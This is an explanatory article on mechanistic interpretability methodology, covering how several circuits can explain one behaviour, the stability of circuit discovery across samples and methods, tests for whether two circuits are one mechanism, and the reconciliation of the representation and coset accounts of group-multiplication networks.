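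The usual remedy is to admit fewer explanations, for example by preferring the autoencoder with fewer active features. For a recording that contains only speech, the separate features are (1, 0) and the blended ones are (1, 1), so this rule selects the separate features. But if speech and music always occur together in equal amounts, the separate features are (1, 1) and the blended ones are (2, 0), so the rule selects the blend. It gives one answer in both cases, but whether that answer is right depends on the data. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about an autoencoder that is mathematically guaranteed to find the concepts that vary in its data. It can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together.

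The remedy for overdetermination is to ask more questions, usually through more targeted interventions. Restricting the admissible explanations can exclude the correct one, as it would have in the example of A and B if we had allowed only circuits with one node.

Matching the remedy to the cause is only a rule of thumb. The two readings of neurons P and Q conflict because of underspecification, since both fit the ordinary activations, but one well-chosen swap would distinguish them without any restriction.

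### Choosing by explanatory virtues

When several explanations fit the experimental results, scientists often choose between them by qualities such as simplicity. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes a list of these qualities, called explanatory virtues, for mechanistic interpretability. The list draws on four accounts of explanation. The work was partly motivated by two papers whose explanations of the same model contradict each other.

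| Account | A good explanation |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | fits the data, makes narrow predictions, was plausible beforehand and connects many observations |
| Thomas Kuhn's | fits the data, is consistent, has a wide scope, is simple and predicts data that nobody used to build it |
| David Deutsch's | makes testable predictions and is hard to vary, meaning that people can't easily adjust it to fit contrary evidence |
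| Nomological | appeals to general laws |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the most important virtues are simplicity, fruitfulness (success with new data) and being hard to vary. They define a virtue as a quality that makes an explanation more likely to be true. They mostly refer readers to the philosopher Samuel Schindler for the full argument, but the reasoning is fairly clear for some virtues. If an explanation predicts new data, its success can't come from having been fitted to those data. And if people could have adjusted an explanation to fit almost any result, its fit with the actual result is little evidence that it is true.

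The link between simplicity and truth is less obvious. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use conspiracy theories as a warning, since they connect many odd facts but need a very complicated story to do it. They concede that the field hasn't settled on a measure of simplicity. Researchers can count an explanation's parts, count the bits needed to write it down, or measure the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently, since an explanation with few parts may need a long description of each.

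Even "the smallest circuit" is ambiguous. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of minimal circuit. In its example, removing any one node from a three-node circuit makes it fail, so the circuit is minimal in a weak sense. But the first node alone also works, because the other two cancel each other out.

The virtues help least when the tie is closest. If two explanations predict the same results for every available experiment, they fit the data equally well and are equally fruitful, so the choice depends on qualities like simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formula for being hard to vary shows how this can go wrong:

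hv(E) = log P(data | E) − complexity(E)

An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise this score. Suppose complexity is the number of nodes, and the data are the ordinary outputs of the network with A and B. All three successful circuits give the data a probability of 1, whose log is 0, so A alone and B alone each score −1 and the circuit with both nodes scores −2. The formula leaves A alone and B alone tied, and rejects the circuit with both nodes, which is the only correct one.

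Once the data include the results of setting A to 1 and B to 1, each single-node circuit gives those results a probability of 0, so its score falls to minus infinity. The circuit with both nodes still scores −2, which is now the highest score. Researchers should therefore run the available experiments before they apply the virtues. Simplicity is an especially risky guide to redundant parts, because it favours leaving out whatever the data don't require. Trained networks do contain redundant parts, such as the Backup Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small.

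Simplicity is more useful for the second XOR network, where it gives us a good reason to drop the formula with the pointless last step. But it doesn't help us determine whether "at least one input is 1" is in the first neuron or the third. Méloux and colleagues found more generally that simplicity never narrowed the choice to one explanation. They also doubt that we should dismiss an entirely different explanation just because it uses one extra node.

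### Underdetermination and the case of mechanics

Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, meaning that the evidence doesn't settle what we should believe. Kyle Stanford distinguishes two forms in *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. Contrastive underdetermination occurs when the same evidence supports several theories about equally well, as with the XOR circuits. Holist underdetermination occurs when a prediction fails and scientists can't tell which of their assumptions to give up. Interpretability researchers face the holist form when an interchange intervention fails, because either the algorithm or the choice of neurons could be wrong.

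Some philosophers hold that all evidence underdetermines every theory. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, calls this little more than speculation and blames an impoverished view of how evidence supports theories. Méloux and colleagues list actual rivals, so their results aren't speculative. But the results don't support the general thesis, because the rivals survived only particular tests and some would fail a further swap.

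Carrier argues in *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube* that when scientists prefer one of several theories that fit the evidence equally well, their choice reveals which other qualities they value. By the same reasoning, a team that publishes one of 85 perfect circuits should explain why it picked that one.

An example helps to assess the comparison that Méloux and colleagues make with Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics. Take a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at position x with velocity v. The Lagrangian version starts from the difference between kinetic and potential energy:

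L = ½mv² − ½kx²

Its general equation of motion then gives m × acceleration = −kx. The Hamiltonian version replaces velocity with momentum, p = mv, and starts from the total energy:

H = p²/2m + ½kx²

In the Hamiltonian description of a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, the position x changes at the rate p/m and the momentum p changes at the rate −kx. Together, these equations describe the same motion as the Lagrangian description. *31 Lectures on Geometric Mechanics* (2024) proves that the two descriptions are equivalent for particles whose forces come from a potential energy, and the proof includes a rule for converting the Lagrangian L into the Hamiltonian H.

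Two theories that make the same predictions are not necessarily the same theory. According to *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (2018), philosophers often treat matching predictions as necessary for equivalence, but only sometimes as sufficient. *Quantum mechanics in configuration space in context* (2026) argues that the Newtonian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics differ in more than form, and that the Newtonian version describes the particles more directly. *On Symmetry and Conserved Quantities in Classical Mechanics* favours the Hamiltonian version for its treatment of symmetry, partly because it allows more ways of changing coordinates, and notes its links to statistical mechanics.

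The comparison with the two versions of mechanics fits some rival explanations of a network much better than others. It fits the XOR formulas that differ only by negation, since a fixed rule translates one into the other and no swap can distinguish them. Researchers can keep whichever formula is more convenient. But the circuits with A alone and B alone make the same predictions only until someone intervenes on the nodes, and the intervention shows that both are incomplete. So before researchers accept two explanations as equivalent, they should look for a translation that also preserves the predicted effects of interventions.

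### Reporting the explanations that remain

If no available experiment separates the candidates, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the surviving explanations rather than choosing one arbitrarily. For the network with A and B, someone who has measured only the ordinary outputs should report that either pathway suffices and that the data don't show whether the network uses one or both. Reporting only one explanation can mislead anyone who relies on it later. For example, the rival circuits that *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested were not functionally interchangeable.

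A reader can't use a list of 910,000 explanations, so researchers also need to state what the explanations that pass have in common. In all 12 mappings that passed the swap test on the second XOR network, the second neuron of the first hidden layer carries "both inputs are 1" or its negation. A researcher can report that with more confidence than any complete explanation, and add that the location of "at least one input is 1" is undecided.

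Circuits that pass the same tests can agree on a claim without sharing a component. The circuit with A alone and the circuit with B alone have no node in common, but both imply that at least one of the two nodes carries the input to the output. A list of the nodes that appear in every surviving circuit would be empty and leave out this shared claim.

Every two groups of neurons can overlap without any neuron belonging to all the groups. If any two of three neurons are enough to flip a model's answer, for instance, each of the three possible pairs shares a neuron with the others, but no neuron is in all three. For nine of the questions that Yavuz studied, any two groups that could flip the answer had at least one neuron in common, which doesn't imply that all the groups shared one. On the *Lion King* question, by contrast, the four groups of four neurons that Yavuz checked by having Qwen3-1.7B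 write out its answer all contained the same two neurons. Those two are good candidates for a shared core, at least among the groups tested.

The remaining uncertainty matters more for some uses than for others. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a researcher who only wants to classify inputs can tolerate features that blend several concepts, as long as a linear classifier can still separate the classes. Steering a model requires finding the right group of directions, but not each direction within it. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual feature.

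For a large model, researchers can report only the explanations they have found. Chen and colleagues searched for rivals by penalising each new circuit for overlapping with earlier ones, and the part common to all the circuits kept shrinking as the collection grew to 20. Researchers who claim that all explanations share some part should therefore describe how hard they looked for one without it.

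## Deciding whether two different circuits are one mechanism

The two perfect circuits that Chen and colleagues found for the indirect object task have 1,158 and 1,289 connections, but share only 96. Researchers usually measure this overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Here it is 96/2,351, or 4.1%.

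Chen and colleagues call such circuits competing mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues also found circuits with different connections, but concluded that they carry out the same computation. The two papers share an author, Jingcheng Niu, so their different conclusions probably depend partly on what counts as a mechanism. If a mechanism is a particular set of parts, circuits with different parts are different mechanisms by definition. If it is the computation that the parts carry out, different circuits may be the same mechanism, and researchers need experiments to find out whether they are.

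### How much circuits vary by chance

Two circuits found in the same network may differ only because each search used a different sample of inputs. A difference between them therefore means little until we know how much a circuit changes when researchers repeat the search with new samples. For this reason, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as a statistical estimate, like an average from a survey.

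When measured exactly, the effect of a typical connection in GPT-2 small varied a lot between inputs, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. Most researchers use faster methods that estimate these effects from gradients (how the output would respond to a tiny change). With those estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A circuit search averages the estimates and keeps the connections with the highest scores, so small changes in the averages can move many connections across the cutoff.

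Méloux and colleagues then repeated the search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, using three models and three tasks. The resulting circuits' Jaccard index averaged 0.561. The average was about 0.79 when they generated new datasets and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, which their own circuits do not achieve on average.

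Changing the method made an even bigger difference. On a task about comparing years, two versions of the search, run on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, found circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only 3, although each circuit matched the full model on about 80% of inputs. On the indirect object task, the circuits had 9 and 6 connections and shared one, but each disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs. Both fail as explanations, so their small overlap isn't evidence of two mechanisms.

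Some of this variation comes from poor estimates, and better methods can reduce it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, improved a standard method that gradually changes the input from one sentence to another and measures the gradient at each step. The standard method assumes that a connection's activation changes by the same amount in every step. Suppose the activation rises by 9 in the first step, when it has no effect on the output, and by 1 in the second, when each unit adds 2 to the output. The standard method multiplies the total rise of 10 by the average gradient of 1 and gets 10. The new method multiplies each step's gradient by the actual rise in that step, adds the results, and gets the true effect, 2. Circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much with the new method as with the standard one.

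Better estimates did not remove the effect of wording. When Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each sentence in a verb agreement task, the circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two groups by sentence template, overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between groups. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, so researchers may never find a complete circuit for the task. But this evidence mostly concerns which connections the circuits contain. To show that the model uses different mechanisms for the templates, researchers would also have to test the circuits from one group on the sentences of the other.

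### Testing a circuit on the other condition

Such a test is called a transfer test. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran it on variants of the same task, such as indirect object sentences with two people and with three. For variants A and B, they calculated

shortfall on B = faithfulness on B of the circuit found on B − faithfulness on B of the circuit found on A

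A transfer counted as failed only if the shortfall was larger than the variation from resampling the test inputs. Of 136 pairs of variants in three models, 43 transferred both ways, 86 transferred one way and 7 transferred neither way. Overlap would have been a poor guide to these results, since the median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that transferred neither way.

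One-way transfer is hard to interpret because one mechanism may include the other, or the two may be distinct and share some parts. It helps to check whether one circuit contains the other. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) did this for protein language models that complete repeated segments. The circuit for approximate repeats contained most components of the circuits for two simpler kinds of repeat, but the simpler circuits could not fully handle approximate repeats. This pattern suggests a shared core with extra parts for the harder cases.

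A circuit that works under both conditions may still contain two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed this by searching for a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on an equal mixture of two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box.

| Inputs used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
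| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit and the box circuit each fail on the other's task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 15% are shared with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit and 28% with both. The search had put two mechanisms into one circuit. High faithfulness across conditions therefore can't establish a single mechanism unless the same parts matter in each condition.

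### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task. The prompt contains a sequence of random words, such as "A B C D", then some other words, then "A B C", and the correct next word is "D". They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. Their search method tests connections one at a time and removes a connection if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold. They ran it three times for each of the five conditions in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

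Repeated searches within a band found circuits that differed almost as much as circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the Jaccard index averaged 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. The gap was statistically reliable in every model but never exceeded 0.032.

To find out whether the differences matter, the researchers started with the connections present in all five conditions. They added the connections found in only one band and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others:

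transfer efficiency = average rise on the other conditions / rise on the connections' own band

In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the connections' own band and by 0.733 elsewhere, so transfer efficiency was 97%. The lowest transfer efficiency in any model was 81%. A value near zero would have meant that the connections helped only with their own band.

The connections that the circuits shared also accounted for most of their performance, but only under a loose definition of "shared". In every model with more than 70 million parameters, the connections present in at least three of the five conditions preserved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. In the largest model, the connections present in all five preserved only 14%. The stricter definition leaves out any step for which the searches kept different routes.

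A study that finds no difference in function needs to show that its method could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy the answer from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not use of the table, while removing the MLPs after the first layer damaged use of the table but not copying. The researchers then ran their full procedure on these six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules, and transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.056. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct, but competing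 mechanisms in an ordinary language model may be harder to separate.

The result also depends on how strictly researchers test a circuit. A strict test keeps only the connections in the circuit, but many studies use a coarser test that keeps all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any of them. For the connections present in all five conditions, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher on the coarse test than on the strict one. In the largest model, the coarse test made a badly incomplete circuit look nearly perfect, raising its accuracy from about 12% to about 97%.

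Swapping activations between bands made the output follow the new activations at least 94% of the time in the four models above 70 million parameters. But each swap replaced everything the network had computed at the last word, and in two of these models it worked best in the final layer, where the answer is almost complete. The answer would probably carry over from there however the network had found it, so those two results are weaker than they first appear.

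Whole circuits also transferred less evenly than one would expect from the efficiency figures. In the largest model, the common-word circuits got 71.7% right on rare words, about 11 points less than the rare-word circuits did. The rare-word circuits had no such shortfall on common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, because the rare-word circuits have more connections. Their smaller study of verb agreement supports this explanation. The rare-word circuits there were not consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, and transfer efficiency was still 94% to 99%.

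### A small overlap that does most of the work

These results suggest that the two circuits, which share only 4.1% of their connections, may not be separate mechanisms. If they were, the second should still work without the first. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from the network, about 93% of the second circuit's connections remained, but accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing between two names. Either the second circuit depends on the 96 shared connections, or the rest of the network interferes with it. Running the second circuit alone, without those 96 connections, would help determine which.

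Other evidence also supports a small shared core. When Chen and colleagues collected 20 circuits, only 11 connections appeared in all of them, but those 11 alone produced the right name over 90% of the time. Three of the 11 were enough for 87%, and removing these three from the 20 circuits reduced their average accuracy to 52%.

Chen and colleagues reply that the core isn't necessary. When they treated sentences with different name orders as separate tasks, they found accurate circuits that used none of the three connections. This is good evidence that the network has alternative routes for each name order, but weaker evidence that the original 20 circuits were 20 mechanisms, since those 20 all relied on the same three connections.

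### Thousands of ways to analyse one task

Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026) asked whether two competent analysts would describe the same network in the same way. The EU's AI Act requires companies to file documentation on how high-risk AI systems work, and an explanation is of little use for that purpose if another analyst would have filed a different one.

Mahale combined options from published software, including search objectives, ablation methods, performance measures and circuit size limits. This gave 15,840 settings for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. More than half produced no circuit under the size rule, which left 7,561 circuits. A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed.

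Two randomly chosen settings led to different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, from 41.1% of the settings, was that the behaviour comes from a distributed circuit in early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that it comes from a sparse circuit in late layers.

Circuit size accounts for much of the disagreement. When the claim mentions only the layers, 57.3% of pairs disagree, but this falls to 27.1% when Mahale compares only circuits of equal size. When the claim also includes the size category, 27.5% of equal-sized pairs disagree. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections never disagreed with others of their size, while between 34% and 58% of equal-sized pairs of smaller circuits did, depending on the size.

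Size also distorted a comparison with random circuits. Among circuits of equal size, discovered ones disagreed 27.5% of the time and random ones 42.3%, so the search methods do find something about the network, though not enough for consistent claims. Overall, however, random circuits disagreed less often than discovered ones (67.7% of pairs), because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every attention head and MLP and so always leads to the same claim.

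Mahale proposes a rule for when a company may file a claim with a regulator. The analyst lists all defensible settings, with a source for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into claims. The analyst then finds the share of settings that lead to the most common claim, π*. The claim may be filed at tolerance α if

π* ≥ 1 − α

If 85 of 100 settings give the same claim, that claim passes at a tolerance of 20% but not at 10%. The indirect object claim fails at 20% because π*, the share of settings that give the most common claim, is 41.1%, below the required 80%. Even the vaguest claim Mahale tested, which had only two possible versions, fails at 20%, with a π* of 72.9%.

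The rule spares a regulator from having to decide which setting is correct. But it measures agreement between settings, which could all share the same error. The result also depends on which settings the analyst lists. A company could pass by listing only similar ones, so someone else should check the list. It also depends on which settings produce circuits. In Mahale's study, one of the four performance measures accounts for 52% of the usable claims because it almost never failed to produce a circuit.

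### Agreement beyond chance

Mahale anticipated the objection that all these circuits might be versions of one mechanism. If they were, Mahale argues, they should be interchangeable, so they should get the same examples right. Simply counting agreements would be misleading, because two accurate circuits agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

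Suppose two circuits are each right on 70% of examples. By chance alone, both would be right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% and both wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would agree on 58%. Kappa is 0 if they agree on 58%, (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.5 if they agree on 79%, and 1 if they always agree.

Mahale's circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples, barely more than expected by chance (kappa = 0.015). Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

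That conclusion is justified if "interchangeable" means making the same mistakes, but it doesn't show that the mechanisms differ. Many of the circuits barely work. A third have only 10 connections, and accuracy at the low end was about 51%, roughly chance. Two circuits that guess will have a kappa near zero whatever the network does.

Kappa can also be near zero for good circuits that share a mechanism. Suppose two searches find the same mechanism but each leaves out a few helpful connections, so that each circuit independently fails on a random 5% of examples. The circuits agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of examples, which is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar pattern. In models above 70 million parameters, their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, but kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band and only 0.15 to 0.27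 for circuits from different bands. If we took a low kappa as proof of different mechanisms, we would have to conclude that repeated searches on the same kind of input found a different mechanism each time.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the verdict.

| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | *Explanation Multiplicity* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
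| Task | Copying, with a smaller study of verb agreement | Indirect object |
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of inputs | Search objective, ablation, performance measure, size limit, prompts and sample |
| Quality of circuits | At least 80% of the model's accuracy above 70 million parameters | About 51% to 95% accuracy, depending on size |
| Measure of sameness | Transfer, shared core and swapped activations | Same claim, and same examples right |
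| Verdict | One mechanism | Inconsistent claims, circuits not interchangeable |

The settings probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed, so they tested the same question on different inputs, while Mahale deliberately changed the method. Ablating with zeros can test a different claim from ablating with averages, so some of Mahale's circuits are explanations of different things and don't conflict. That doesn't excuse a company that files one of them without saying which question it was meant to answer. Even fixing the performance measure, the most influential single choice, left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement.

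The answer also depends on how sameness is measured, because claims about early and late layers can both come from one mechanism. In the explanation by Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small detects the repeated name before later heads copy the other name, so a small circuit might include only the late steps while a large one also includes the early ones. This would fit Mahale's two most common claims, which pair early layers with large circuits and late layers with small ones. Circuit size can't fully explain the conflict, though, because circuits of equal size also lead to conflicting claims.

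The model and the task could also be responsible, since GPT-2 small has backup heads for the indirect object task. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160M, one of the models Bayat Makou and colleagues used, but had not run it when the paper came out. The replication will keep the indirect object task, so it can't show whether the copying task made the difference. A more direct test would be to run transfer tests on Mahale's more accurate circuits and Mahale's claim program on the 75 copying circuits.

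Until someone does this, both main findings can be true, because a network may have one mechanism for a task while current methods describe it inconsistently. Bayat Makou and colleagues give good evidence that word frequency doesn't change how Pythia copies. Mahale gives good evidence that an analyst shouldn't make a claim about GPT-2 small based on a single setting, but not that GPT-2 small has many mechanisms for the indirect object task.

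### What each claim has to show

Shared components and equal performance are not enough to decide whether two circuits are one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a finding by Franco and colleagues that the same attention head in the indirect object task can carry different signals in different sentence templates, so even identical parts may do different things. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) describes two explanations with the same outputs but different intermediate steps. Both score perfectly on causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that an explanation treats as equivalent. Allowing only linear maps between activations and the explanations' variables makes it possible to tell the two apart.

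Before claiming that two circuits are one mechanism or that they are different mechanisms, researchers should check that each circuit is faithful under a strict test, use the same settings for both, and repeat each search to see how much the circuits vary by chance. The two claims then need different evidence.

| Question | Evidence for the same mechanism | Evidence for different mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
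| Does each circuit work on the other's inputs? | Yes, in both directions, within the noise | No, in either direction, even at equal size |
| What do the unshared connections do? | They help equally under both conditions | They help only under their own condition |
| What happens when researchers ablate parts of the full network? | The same parts matter under both conditions | Removing one set damages only the first condition, and removing another damages only the second |
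| What happens when they swap intermediate activations? | One algorithm predicts the results under both conditions | The two conditions need different algorithms |
| Could the method have given the other answer? | It detects a difference in a network known to have two mechanisms | It finds no difference between repeated searches under one condition |

The first three rows don't apply directly to two circuits for the same inputs, such as the pair with 96 shared connections. Researchers can instead remove one circuit's unshared part from the full network, check whether the other circuit still works, and then do the reverse. If each circuit works without the other's unshared part, the network has two sufficient pathways. Finding out whether both follow the same algorithm requires a separate test, using swaps at intermediate steps.

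If the circuits come from two different models, researchers can't compare their connections directly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an explanation without first finding that explanation.

When the tests give mixed results, the question remains open. The circuits for the two groups of verb agreement templates in GPT-2 small hardly overlap, which is a reason to suspect two mechanisms. But Wu and colleagues report only a single example of using one sentence's circuit on another, in which the model favoured the wrong verb form, and one failure can't establish how the groups differ.

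## Joining two explanations into one

When two explanations of one behaviour each pass their own tests but say different things, each may have captured part of what the network does. Researchers can then try to join them, and there are four main ways to do this:

- As levels of one account. One explanation gives the steps and the other gives the parts that carry them out, like the three-step recipe for the indirect object task and the list of 26 attention heads.
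- As accounts of different inputs. Each explanation holds for some inputs, which may be true of the two groups of verb agreement circuits in GPT-2 small.
- As parallel pathways whose effects add, like the position and name signals in the S-Inhibition Heads.
- As special cases of a more general account. A method for adding hours on a clock, for example, may be one case of a method that works for many operations.

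### Combination and conjunction

A real combination of two explanations includes both and describes how the mechanisms they describe interact, so it predicts the result of an intervention that neither explanation predicted alone. Merely joining them with the word "and" adds no predictions to those the two explanations already made.

The S-Inhibition Heads pass this test. Reversing only the position signal lowered the logit difference by 4.54, and reversing only the name signal lowered it by 1.78. If the two effects add, reversing both signals should give a logit difference of −2.77, which is fairly close to the measured −3.16.

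*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar demand of any explanation that has parts. The paper warns that researchers who divide a network badly can describe every part correctly and still not explain the whole. It therefore requires that the descriptions be detailed enough to reconstruct what each part does, within a set tolerance, and that the parts together reproduce the whole. The tolerance has to be chosen carefully because small errors can grow. If each part doubles any error it receives, an error of 0.01 in the first part becomes 5.12 after nine more.

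What a combination has to add depends on how researchers join the explanations.

| Way of joining | What the combination adds | Intervention that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Which part carries which step | Change one part and check that only its step changes |
| Different inputs | A rule for which explanation applies | Apply the rule to new inputs, and swap activations between the groups |
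| Parallel pathways | A rule for combining the effects | Change both pathways at once |
| Special cases | A general rule | Test a case that neither explanation covered |

Addition is only one possible rule for combining parallel pathways. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes language models as collections of mechanisms that complement, duplicate or drown out one another. Adding the separate effects would be wrong for duplicate pathways, such as nodes A and B in the tiny network where either node alone is enough.

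### Two accounts of group multiplication

The best-documented attempt to join two conflicting explanations concerns small networks that learn to combine shuffles of five cards. There are 120 such shuffles, and together they form what mathematicians call the group S₅. Doing two shuffles in a row always has the same effect as a single shuffle, and the network has to name that shuffle when given the two, x and y. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible pairs.

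The network has one layer of neurons between input and output, and its score for a possible answer z is

score(z) = bias(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y))

Neuron i adds two numbers, one that depends on the first shuffle and one that depends on the second. ReLU turns negative totals into zero. The weight uᵢ(z) then determines how much the neuron raises or lowers the score of z.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained these networks with representation theory, which describes the members of a group as matrices. ("Representation" has a different meaning in the rest of interpretability.) Multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. Some representations split into smaller ones, and those that don't are called irreducible. The paper proposed that the network looks up the matrices for x and y, multiplies them, and compares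 the product with the matrix of each possible answer.

The same method works for adding hours on a clock, where each hour is a rotation of 30 degrees. To add 7 and 8, we rotate by 210 degrees and then by 240, which ends at 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. To score a possible answer, we rotate back by that answer and take the trace of the resulting matrix (the sum of its diagonal), which is twice the cosine of the remaining angle. The correct answer, 3 o'clock, gets the highest score, 2, while 4 o'clock gets 1.73 and 9 o'clock gets −2.

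The evidence for this account was strong. In the main S₅ network, two irreducible representations, sign and standard, explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. The sign representation records only whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps, while the standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the neurons' activity that matched the standard matrix of the combined shuffle, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

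In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup and reached a different conclusion. Their explanation uses cosets, which are equal-sized classes that divide up a group. One coset contains the 24 shuffles that move the card in position 1 to position 5. A neuron can check whether the combined shuffle belongs to this coset by comparing the position where the first shuffle puts the card from position 1 with the position from which the second shuffle moves a card to position 5.

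| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number if the first shuffle sends the card here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number if the second shuffle takes the card from here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two numbers cancel only if the positions match, in which case the combined shuffle moves the card from position 1 to position 5. If the first shuffle sends the card to position 2 but the second takes a card from position 4, the total is 4, so the neuron fires and the network favours answers that don't move the card from 1 to 5. ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. Checking all 25 pairs of start and end positions is enough to identify any shuffle.

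Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on the shuffles of six cards. In over 99.2% of neurons, the numbers varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, usually by a factor of more than a million. Removing the neurons that lacked this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

### Where the two accounts conflict

The two papers describe different algorithms for the same kind of network on the same task, so their explanations are not two levels of one account. Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the neurons multiply matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. They argued that the activations match irreducible representations only as a by-product of the cosets. They also noted that the two descriptions can't be translations of each other, because S₅ has many more subgroups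 than irreducible representations.

To support their account, Stander and colleagues intervened on the networks. Reversing the sign of one input's numbers reduced accuracy to 0%, while doing so for both inputs left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, which they considered a strange result that the representation account doesn't predict.

But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that these interventions can't single out the coset account. They repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53, where the count returns to 0 after 52. Because 53 is prime, the group's only smaller subgroup is the trivial one, so a network can't use the coset method. Every intervention still changed performance in the same direction as before.

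| Intervention | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two inputs' numbers | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

### The joined account

Wu and colleagues found structure in the weights that both earlier teams had missed. The matrices of a representation can move a vector to many places, but the vectors in these networks come from a small set, and each matrix only rearranges the vectors within that set. With three cards, the set could be the corners of an equilateral triangle, since every shuffle corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves corners onto corners. For the standard representation of S₅, the set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

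Each neuron uses two vectors from the set, b and b′, and a third vector a, which all neurons in the same circuit share. Apart from scale, its weights are

l(x) = b · ρ(x)a,  r(y) = −a · ρ(y)b′,  u(z) = −b · ρ(z)b′

where ρ(x) is the matrix for shuffle x. The circuit needs at least one neuron for every pair of vectors, so a set of five needs 25.

Both earlier observations follow from these formulas. The weights are combinations of matrix entries from one irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. They are also constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had found, because shuffles that send a given vector to the same place give the same number.

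For the input weights of a single neuron, the new description is logically equivalent to the two old observations together. Wu and colleagues added the relations between a neuron's input and output weights and between different neurons. These additions are substantial, since all 100 of the S₅ networks they trained showed both of the earlier patterns, but the full account fitted only 55 of them.

The additions also let Wu and colleagues replace all of a network's weights with the values their formulas prescribe, which the earlier accounts were too incomplete to allow. The loss always fell in the networks that the account fitted, so the differences between the formulas and the real weights were not helping those networks perform their task.

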